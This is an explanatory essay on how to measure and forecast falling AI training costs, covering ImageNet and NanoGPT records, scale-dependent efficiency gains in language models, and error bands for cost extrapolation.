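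Progress in related areas of computing can stay steady for decades. Hernandez and Brown cite a 21-year record for software that solves mixed-integer problems, which businesses use for tasks such as scheduling. On fixed hardware, the software's speed doubled about every 13 months. They attribute part of this steadiness to the benchmark, which combines 1,892 problems of varying difficulty. A single accuracy target doesn't average over many problems, so one successful idea can suddenly reduce the compute needed to reach it. The benchmark's designer also ran Gurobi, a company that sells this software, and so had a reason to show large gains.

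### Which tasks get a cost record

Hernandez and Brown measured only tasks on which progress had already been large and widely recognised, and they are unsure whether others, such as certain kinds of reasoning, would show similar rates. They also cite Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in six areas of computing. Grace advises readers to treat the review's estimates as optimistic, because fast-moving problems attract more attention and problems with good measures are probably easier to improve.

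SQuAD shows how much a cost record depends on people choosing to compete. Only four priced entries ever beat DAWNBench's cheapest starting run, and one team made all four. Without that team, the official price would have stayed at $5.78 until the contest closed in 2020, and an analyst might have concluded that question answering wasn't getting cheaper.

These records also leave out most failed attempts. The Yale students described theirs, but most entrants submit only what worked, which METR lists as a reason to read the speedrun's history with caution. A table of successful changes shows how much each one saved, but not how many attempts it took to find it.

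Cost also limits which tasks can have a contest. The Yale students tested their final change with ten runs, which would cost about $5.40 at 54 cents each, not counting compilation. Ten training runs at GPT-4's estimated $40 million each would cost $400 million. People can search for savings by trial and error on a small model, but repeating even one frontier training run is a major investment. The detailed cost curves therefore come mostly from tasks that were already cheap when the competition began.

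Savings found on small tasks can still carry over to large models. Jordan developed many of Muon's details while trying to train CIFAR-10 networks faster, then used the optimizer in the NanoGPT speedrun. Developers later adopted it for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two of the large language models that METR names. This is good evidence that Muon is useful at that scale, but it doesn't establish that Muon saved as much there as in the speedrun.

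## Why measured efficiency gains depend on scale

The Muon optimizer helped both a 124-million-parameter speedrun model and much larger commercial ones, but a method that works at two sizes may save far more compute at one than at the other. Anyone who applies the rate of efficiency gains measured on ImageNet to frontier models assumes that the savings are the same at both scales. Language models are better for testing this assumption than image classifiers, because their training budgets span a much wider range.

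### One rate for every size

The most widely used estimate of the rate of efficiency gains in language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation to published results, adapting the method Erdil and Besiroglu had used on ImageNet. The results covered about 231 models, each measured by its loss on one of three standard text collections.

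**loss = E + A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective training text)^β**

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model gets more parameters and trains on more tokens of text. Better methods have the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters and the number of tokens by factors that grow at constant yearly rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. In the preferred fit, better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

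*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. If the compute required halves every eight months, that gain takes about nine and a half years, and eleven years would produce a 93,000-fold gain. The statistical uncertainty in the halving time matters more than this discrepancy. Over ten years, halving every 14 months gives a 380-fold gain, while halving every five months gives a 17-million-fold gain.

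The equation also assumes that a year of progress improves efficiency by the same factor for small and large models. Anson Ho's team tried versions in which the exponents α and β could change. These predicted the loss of models left out of the fit almost as well as the preferred version, so the published results can't show whether the gain is the same at every size.

### Testing the improvements directly

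Gundlach and colleagues, mainly at MIT, trained their own models to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 times |
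| AdamW, a newer optimizer, instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

The changes improved efficiency less in combination than their separate effects implied. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes made since 2017 gives a factor of 3.55, but the measured gain from all four together was only 1.33. Including the earlier switch from the LSTM, the main type of language network before the Transformer, raised the predicted gain to 21.7 and the measured gain to 7.9.

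Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing one part from a system designed around it does more damage than replacing all the parts together. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. The organisers of DAWNBench found similar interactions in their CIFAR-10 test. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though, because the measured gains depend on the method. Curves fitted across several model sizes give gains of 1.33 and 7.9, while single training runs give 2.7 and 5.9.

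Some improvements are hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They used a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a gap of a factor of 290 to 22,000.

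### The Transformer's growing lead

The missing factor could come from improvements that save more compute on larger models. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to about 29 million. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a Transformer can relate each token directly to the earlier ones.

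They subtracted an estimated unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest, where C is training compute in FLOP:

**LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067**

**Early Transformer: remaining loss = 74.9 × C^−0.089**

**Modern Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093**

Increasing compute tenfold reduces the remaining loss by 14% for the LSTM and by about 19% for both the early and modern Transformers, so the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the changes between them save about the same fraction of compute at every scale.

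Efficiency gains often depend on scale elsewhere in computing too. A simple method for sorting a list takes about n² steps for n items, while a better one takes about n × log₂ n. The better method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites Sherry and Thompson, who surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms and also found that better algorithms mattered more on larger problems.

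### The gain as a function of compute

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute an older method needs to match a newer one. It varies with the compute budget unless the two methods' power laws have the same exponent.

Suppose the older method's remaining loss is a × C^−p and the newer method's is b × C^−q. Setting the two losses equal gives the budget the older method would need to match the newer one. Dividing it by the newer method's budget, C, gives the gain:

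**gain(C) = (a ÷ b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)**

For the LSTM and the early Transformer, q/p − 1 is 0.33, so the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in budget. The table applies the formula to two budgets typical of ImageNet runs and one typical of a large language model. The ImageNet runs only indicate the size of the budget, since both methods compared are language models.

| Transformer's budget | Typical use of that budget | Budget the LSTM would need | Gain |
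|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | Matching AlexNet with EfficientNet-b0 | 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP | 14 times |
| 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP | Standard ResNet-50 run | 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 87 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Notable language model of 2023 | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,400 times |

The same pair of methods therefore differs by a factor of 14 at the smallest budget and 1,400 at the largest. Gundlach and colleagues report 1,309 at the largest budget, and the discrepancy probably comes from rounding in the published exponents.

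Their formal definition starts from the older method's budget, so 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a gain of about 230 instead of 1,400. But their figures for 2023 match the fitted curves only if C is the newer method's budget, as in the table. Two published gains at "the same scale" can therefore differ sixfold because one is measured from the older method's budget and the other from the newer method's.

The 1,400-fold gain also measures something different from the 44-fold ImageNet saving. Hernandez and Brown compared two networks that had both reached AlexNet's accuracy. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has seen the compute needed for that result fall 1,400-fold. A large gain at the frontier comes mostly from results that the old method never reached, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the compute needed for an existing result falls.

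### Reconstructing the frontier gain

The second scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify is in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla.

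At small budgets the two rules perform almost equally well. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, a developer following the Kaplan rule at 10^18 FLOP uses only about 7% more compute than necessary. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP it uses 3.7 times as much as necessary, and at 10^24 FLOP about 18 times. A team that compared the rules only at 10^18 FLOP could reasonably have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

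Gundlach and colleagues combine their estimates for 2023 budgets as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on this measure. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

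The extrapolation extends to the 2023 budget, which is about 65,000 times larger than the largest Transformer run (about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token). Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents. Changing that difference by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860.

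Better tuning might also improve the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer one at every size, but they didn't search every setting at every scale. Droppo and Elibol found a similar difference between the two designs in speech modelling, while several other studies found that changing the network design barely affects the exponent. There is fairly good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, but the figure of 3,360 is only a rough estimate.

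At 10^16 FLOP, the same reconstruction gives about a 20-fold gain over the eleven years, or 1.3 times a year. That is slower than the 1.7 times a year that Hernandez and Brown measured for AlexNet-level accuracy, and slower than the usual improvement in hardware. But progress on small models can also be fast. The NanoGPT record fell 33-fold in two years, partly through methods invented after 2023, the last year covered by Gundlach and colleagues' analysis.

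### The choice of reference method

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design trained with 4.1 times as much compute each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the yearly improvement against that baseline is zero.

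The series introduces no new algorithms, so the gain over the LSTM grows only because each model has a larger compute budget than the last. The formula above gives a similar rate, since 4.1^0.33 is about 1.6. Some of the progress that *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes to passing years may therefore have come from rising compute budgets, and that part would stop if budgets stopped growing.

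Comparing methods at a fixed ImageNet accuracy avoids part of this problem. But the choice of accuracy still matters, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated shorter halving times at higher accuracies.

### Budgets that depend on the quality of methods

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out another way fitted rates can be wrong. The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. In practice some have better methods, and they probably know this from small experiments before deciding how much to spend on a large run.

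This can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates progress. If better methods instead let a developer stay ahead while using less text, the equation overestimates progress. Whitfill finds both cases plausible.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results using the dataset sizes and dates of the real models and a true improvement of 45% a year. The equation gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the hidden quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

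There is some evidence that the published rate is too high. Experiments that keep methods fixed put β, the exponent for training text, at about 0.37, while the fit to published models gives about 0.04. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so as a first approximation the published rate is about nine times too high. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

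Dividing the whole rate by nine would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, leaving only a threefold gain over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues measured a sixfold to eightfold gain on small models, so the correction factor is probably much smaller than nine, though the bias may still be serious.

### First arrival and later catch-up

Newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss, and they also disagree about what to measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a result falls after somebody first achieves it. Frontier progress is the improvement, due to better methods, in the best performance available from a given amount of compute.

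Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the result is possible and may know how the first team achieved it. They can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model, even though distillation requires that model.

The ImageNet curve is a catch-up measure too, but a more restricted one. Language-model developers can also replace the training data to catch up with less compute, an option that entrants in DAWNBench and the NanoGPT contest don't have.

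A MIRI researcher measured catch-up, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score, from 2023 to 2025. The researcher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, the researcher fitted a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

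The individual lines vary widely. In the full version of the post, the compute needed to reach a score of 30 falls 17-fold a year, and for a score of 45 it falls 30,000-fold. For a score of 50 it falls only 2.1-fold, based on two models released about five weeks apart. The steepest lines heavily influence the weighted average, so the median is the safer summary.

One commenter argued that the result was due to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers seemed to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. The researcher removed both models and still found a median of 16 and an average of 44. The commenter withdrew the claim but still objected that newer models may have seen benchmark questions during training, or that their developers may have targeted the benchmarks. Many newer models also use reasoning, which raises scores by using more compute for each answer, so some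 of the compute moves from training to use.

These objections all suggest that 16 is too high as a measure of real capability. Missing compute estimates for many commercial models could bias the result either way. The researcher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. The commenter predicted a fall of about 13-fold for one score by September 2026, so the two disagreed more about what the measurements mean than about what they were likely to be.

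### A combined scale of benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid relying on a single index by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from 1,324 scores. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then relate capability to training compute:

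**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Comparisons of models within each of three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models, gave an average k of 0.168. The models in a generation share a training recipe, so differences between them come mostly from compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

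That estimate depends heavily on k. The values from the first two Llama generations give yearly factors of five and four, but the lower value from Llama 3.1 gives 20, because a lower k means that better methods account for more of the improvement. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to nine.

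Comparing models with the same recipe reduces the problem Whitfill describes. But Ho and colleagues assume that k is the same for every recipe, which rules out scale-dependent gains. They didn't have enough data to test that assumption.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | Loss on text | 1.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | Loss on text | 2.1 times |
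| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text | 2.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Combined benchmark score | 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | Combined benchmark score | 9 times |
| MIRI, catch-up | Average benchmark score | 16 or 60 times |

The first three estimates cover only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect later training, including training in reasoning. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. One improvement of that size, spread over two or three years, could explain much of the difference between the loss-based and benchmark-based estimates.

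Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time, at 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the fit to loss on text, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. These are different quantities, so their similarity is weak support for a common rate.

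Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but cautions that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It says most of the progress may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic" the wrong word for it. If so, even a correct rate for language models would be a poor guide to progress on tasks with a fixed training set, such as ImageNet, and vice versa.

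### Better methods without more compute

Scale dependence matters most when compute and methods stop growing together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple models of how compute and methods combine. In both models, A is the quality of methods, T is training compute and C now stands for capability.

**Usual model: C = A × T**

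**Extreme scale-dependent model: C = min(A, T) × T**

Suppose A and T both equal 10, which gives a capability of 100 in either model. If researchers then improve A to 1,000 without extra compute, capability rises to 10,000 in the usual model. In the second model it stays at 100, and reaches 10,000 only when T rises to 100. Multiplying compute by a single efficiency gain to get effective compute is therefore valid in the usual model but gives a badly wrong result in the second.

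Cunningham and colleagues write that the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That is too strong for frontier budgets, where the evidence is extrapolated from small experiments. Their extreme model is only an illustration. The fitted curves imply that an LSTM's disadvantage grows steadily with compute and that better methods don't suddenly stop helping at any point.

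Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) also offers a different explanation for why measured efficiency gains depend on scale. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing and had little reason to look for anything else. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that save compute at a fixed budget. The paper therefore treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past progress is not a valid guide to future progress.

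## How far a fitted cost curve can be extended

A forecaster can extend a cost curve forward in time, to estimate what the same accuracy will cost in a later year, or to higher accuracy, to estimate what a better result would cost today. People have tried both with ImageNet, and the two kinds of forecast go wrong for different reasons.

### ARK Invest's one-dollar forecast

ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020) put the price of training ResNet-50 on a public cloud at about $1,000 in 2017 and $10 in 2019. The investment firm inferred a tenfold fall each year and concluded in May 2020 that the price should reach $1 by the end of that year. The lowest known price was $7.43 in March 2020 and $4.59 in 2021, so the forecast was too low by a factor of at least 4.6. Extending the same rate another year would have given a price of 10 cents in 2021, when the lowest known price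 was 46 times as high.

Even at the time, there were reasons to doubt ARK Invest's forecast. The 2018 record of $12.60 had stood through all of 2019, so the "tenfold a year" rate came from averaging one very large fall over two years. The contest closed in March with a lowest price of $7.43. For the forecast to come true, the price had to fall another sevenfold in under eight months, although the contest had been the main reason to publish low prices and was now over.

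ARK Invest attributed the earlier fall in training cost to a 16-fold gain from chips and systems built for deep learning and an eightfold gain from software and training methods. Much of the hardware gain came from adding special circuits to the chips, which was a one-time improvement. The firm also noted that Amazon had not cut the V100's rental price since it began offering the chip in 2017. Another tenfold fall in 2020 would have had to come almost entirely from software, or from a new chip that was much cheaper to use.

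The firm has since lowered its estimate of how fast costs fall. According to ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030*, it now estimates that the cost of training neural networks falls by 75% a year, or fourfold. Even that rate would have been too fast for ImageNet after 2020, since it would have cut the training cost from $7.43 to $1 by about September 2021.

### A random walk with drift

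ARK Invest gave a single number with no range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how wide such a range should be by testing simple extrapolations on the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. They estimated each technology's trend from the few years before a past date, then compared the forecast with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way, looking up to 20 years ahead.

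Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

**log price this year = log price last year + μ + shock**

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the price, and it is negative when the price falls. The shock is a random number whose typical size is K, the volatility. In a random walk, an unusually good year has a permanent effect on the price, whereas fitting a straight line to the logged prices treats that year as a temporary departure from the line. The random walk is more realistic for training costs, because a trick that halves the cost this year is still available next year.

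The estimate of the drift, μ, is the last log price minus the first, divided by the number of yearly changes, *m*, because the prices in between cancel out. ARK Invest's rate is essentially this estimate, since a fall from $1,112.64 to $12.60 in two years is 9.4-fold a year. K depends on how much the yearly changes differ from one another, so it can't be estimated from the total fall alone.

For a forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond derive the expected size of the error:

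**expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)**

The τ term in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows faster because an error in the yearly rate repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record. The fraction in the middle accounts for estimating K from the same few changes used to estimate the drift.

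Taking the square root gives the typical error in multiples of K:

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

In the historical tests, forecast errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, and they shrank as Farmer and Lafond used longer records. However, the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. Years when costs fall quickly tend to follow one another, and a version of the model that allows for this fits much better. Beyond 11 years, there was also some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast.

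Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. On their fitted line, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the log price. Solar panels, whose price fell by about 10% a year, had a K of 0.15, and DNA sequencing, whose cost more than halved each year, had a K of 0.83.

### The error band for ImageNet

The method needs one price a year, so the calculation uses the lowest known price at the end of each.

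| Year | Price | Natural log | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,112.64 | 7.014 | |
| 2018 | $12.60 | 2.534 | −4.481 |
| 2019 | $12.60 | 2.534 | 0 |
| 2020 | $7.43 | 2.006 | −0.528 |
| 2021 | $4.59 | 1.524 | −0.482 |

The four annual changes in log price add up to −5.491, so their mean, μ, is −1.373, which corresponds to a 3.9-fold fall in price each year. If the price keeps falling at that rate for five more years, the log price in 2026 will be 1.524 − 6.863 = −5.339, which is a price of 0.48 cents.

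The squared differences between the four changes and their average add up to 13.05. Dividing by three gives 4.35, and the square root gives a K of 2.09. With *m* = 4 and τ = 5, the last bracket of the formula is 5 + 25/4 = 11.25. The standard error is then:

**2.09 × √11.25 = 7.0 in natural logs, or 7.0 ÷ 2.303 = 3.0 orders of magnitude**

The range within one standard error of the forecast runs from less than a thousandth of a cent to $5.24, and the upper end is more than training cost in 2021.

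That calculation leaves out the middle fraction, which is 3 when *m* is 4. Including it raises the error to 5.3 orders of magnitude. K is estimated from so few changes that it might be badly wrong, which makes very large errors much more likely than under a normal distribution. A 95% interval would extend almost ten orders of magnitude each way. Such an interval shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how little can be predicted about the next five years from five prices.

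The ImageNet series would not have qualified for Farmer and Lafond's study, which included only technologies whose fall in cost was statistically significant at the 10% level. The same test on the four changes in the ImageNet series gives a p-value of about 14%. Nearly all of the fall came in one year, so the test does not rule out chance.

Excluding 2017 changes the result substantially. The three remaining changes give a 1.4-fold fall per year, a K of 0.29 and a forecast of 85 cents for 2026. The standard error, calculated as before, is 1.07 in natural logs, or a factor of 2.9 in either direction, so the one-standard-error range is 29 cents to $2.48.

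Leaving out the 88-fold drop of 2018 narrows the band because the formula treats that drop as an ordinary shock that could recur in any year and in either direction. The drop contributes 74% of the squared differences, and it pulls the average so far down that the three quiet years look like large upward shocks. Without it, K falls sevenfold, which narrows the band much more than the shorter record widens it.

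There is good reason to drop the first year, because some of the fall in cost came from the start of the contest and won't recur. But this choice is made after seeing the data, and it leaves only three changes, one of which is zero. With *m* = 3, the middle fraction of the formula is infinite, and a 95% interval runs from under a cent to $84.

A forecaster can get a more usable range by estimating K from other technologies. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology whose cost falls 1.4-fold a year has a K of about 0.28, close to the 0.29 measured here. Treating 0.28 as known gives a 95% interval from about 12 cents to $6. This interval excludes the half-cent forecast but allows for no fall in price since 2021. Accounting for runs of good years would widen it further.

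Another option is to extend only the hardware part of the fall, which has a steadier record. Epoch AI reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Five years at that rate would cut the training cost from $4.59 to about 63 cents without any better training methods. This assumes that cloud rental prices follow chip prices, which they did not for the V100 in its first years.

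### Floors under the price

If the logarithm of a price follows a random walk, the price can keep halving forever, but real costs usually include a part that doesn't fall. Farmer and Lafond give the example of coal power, where fuel is about 40% of the cost. The price of coal has shown no long-run fall in 150 years, and cheaper power plants can't bring the cost of electricity below the cost of the coal. Burning coal more efficiently would help, but Farmer and Lafond expect a gain of at most a factor of two.

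At a given hardware price, the compute needed to process the training data limits how far the cost of a run can fall. Training ResNet-50 takes about 23 billion FLOP per full-size image, so one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million images takes about 2.9 × 10^16 FLOP. An H100 running at its peak half-precision speed for a dense network, about 990 trillion operations per second, would need about 30 seconds, which costs about 0.8 cents at $1 an hour. The half a cent forecast for 2026 therefore wouldn't cover a single pass even at perfect utilisation, and the standard recipe makes 90 passes.

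Several changes can lower this floor. Smaller images need fewer operations, and EfficientNet-b0 needs about a tenth as many per image as ResNet-50. A team might also leave out photographs that add little to the network's accuracy. But each of these savings has a limit. Cutting the number of passes from 90 to 15 saves a factor of six, and a second sixfold cut would leave the network two and a half passes to learn 1,000 categories.

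Start-up and billing costs are harder to remove with better methods. Alibaba's machine with eight V100s cost about $20.50 an hour, or 34 cents a minute. If a provider charged for at least one minute, no run on that machine could cost less than 34 cents. Two minutes spent loading software and images would add 68 cents. On sixteen such machines, every idle minute would cost more than $5.

A fixed cost is hard to detect in the early part of a cost curve. Suppose 50 cents of the run's $4.59 cost never falls and the rest halves every two years. After five years the run costs $1.22, compared with 81 cents if the whole cost had halved every two years, a difference that is hard to notice in a noisy record. After ten years it costs 63 cents compared with 14 cents, so a forecast that leaves out the fixed cost is too low by a factor of more than four.

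Rounding limits how far a recorded cost can fall, even if the true cost keeps falling. Stanford DAWN published prices in whole cents, and by 2019 two entries in its table for the cost of classifying ImageNet images were $0.00. Its lowest price for training on CIFAR-10 was 2 cents, so its CIFAR-10 table could show only one or two more drops.

People also lose interest in reducing a cost that is already low. When a run cost $1,112.64, halving the price saved $556, so a week of an engineer's time at an assumed $500 a day would have paid for itself after five runs. At $4.59 a run, it would take nearly 1,100 runs. The price may then stop falling even though better methods are possible, because nobody has a reason to look for them or publish the result, and the record would look the same as if the price had reached a technical limit.

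### The price of higher accuracy

Extending the curve towards higher accuracy depends on how steeply compute rises as error falls. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks to estimate this. For ImageNet, they found that error falls with the 0.11th power of the operations a network needs for one pass:

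**error ∝ operations^(−0.11), so operations ∝ (1 ÷ error)^9**

Halving the error therefore takes about 500 (2^9) times as many operations. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to between 128 and about 15,000 times as many operations.

The number of operations in one pass doesn't account for how long the network trains. Thompson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from the hardware used, multiplying the number of processors by their speed and by the training time. This gave an exponent of about 14.

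Thompson and colleagues also derive a theoretical lower limit on how fast compute must grow as error falls. A flexible network needs at least as many parameters as training examples, and training compute grows with parameters times examples, so it grows at least with the square of the number of examples. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples and 16 times as much compute. Compute therefore grows at least with the fourth power of the reduction in error. Thompson and colleagues take the gap between 4 and the measured exponents as a sign that much more efficient methods may exist.

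"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" projects the cost of reducing ImageNet error from 11.5%, the best result at the time. This is top-1 error, since the best top-5 error was already far lower. The projected costs assume the methods and hardware of 2020.

| Error | Compute, power law | Cost, power law | Cost, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 10^23 FLOP | $1 million | $1 million |
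| 5% | 10^28 FLOP | $100 billion | $10^19 |
| 1% | 10^37 FLOP | $10^20 | $10^112 |

The exponential curve fits the existing results about as well as the power law does. At 5% error, its projected cost is 100 million times higher than the power law's, and at 1% the comparison is meaningless. Data from networks with errors above 11% can't show which curve is right below 5%.

The power-law column uses an exponent of about 14. With an exponent of 9, reaching an error of 5% would cost about $1.8 billion, 1/55 as much.

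Another pair of prices gives a rough check on the curve's steepness. Thompson and colleagues say that NoisyStudent, a leading network of 2019, trained on about 1,000 of Google's TPU v3 chips for six days. At $1.25 per chip-hour, that is $180,000. A few months later, the cheapest run to reach ResNet-50's top-1 error of about 24% cost $7.43. Reducing the error by slightly more than half multiplied the price by about 24,000, which corresponds to an exponent of 13.7.

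The close match with 14 is partly luck, because one team had tuned its run to be cheap and the other was aiming for accuracy. If careful tuning could have made NoisyStudent ten times cheaper, the exponent would be 10.6. With either exponent, the last few points of accuracy cost far more than all the earlier ones.

### Objections to the projections

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend these sums. They argued that progress would stall unless methods became much more efficient. The obvious objection is that methods do become more efficient. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* had reported the 16-month halving time only a few months earlier.

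Thompson and colleagues' data show a faster rate than that. When they added a time trend, three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, which means the compute needed for a given result halved about every 11 months. At this rate, closing the 100,000-fold gap to 5% error would take 15 years, or about ten if chips also improved 1.4-fold a year. But they doubt that the rate applies to new records. Better methods may mostly reduce the compute needed to match old results, and finding those methods may take more compute.

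The exponent also depends on which variable is predicted from the other. Compute explains only 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance, since some teams had much better methods than others. Thompson and colleagues predicted performance from compute and then inverted the result. Predicting compute from performance, on the same data, would give an exponent of 0.43 ÷ 0.11, or about 4. Their higher exponent describes the compute a typical method would need to reach a given error, while the lower one describes what the teams that reached it typically used, and those teams tended to have good methods. A forecaster estimating the cost of a new record probably wants an exponent between the two.

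The power law also implies that enough compute can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. But each ImageNet photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects, so a classifier may never reach an error of 1% on its first guess, however much compute is used to train it.

Under Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, error cannot fall below about 12% with 2022 methods and only ImageNet's own images, however much compute is used. Reaching 5% with those methods would take roughly five million times as many images, or about six trillion. Thompson and colleagues' power law puts the cost of reaching 5% at $100 billion, while Erdil and Besiroglu's equation implies that no amount of compute would be enough without the extra images.

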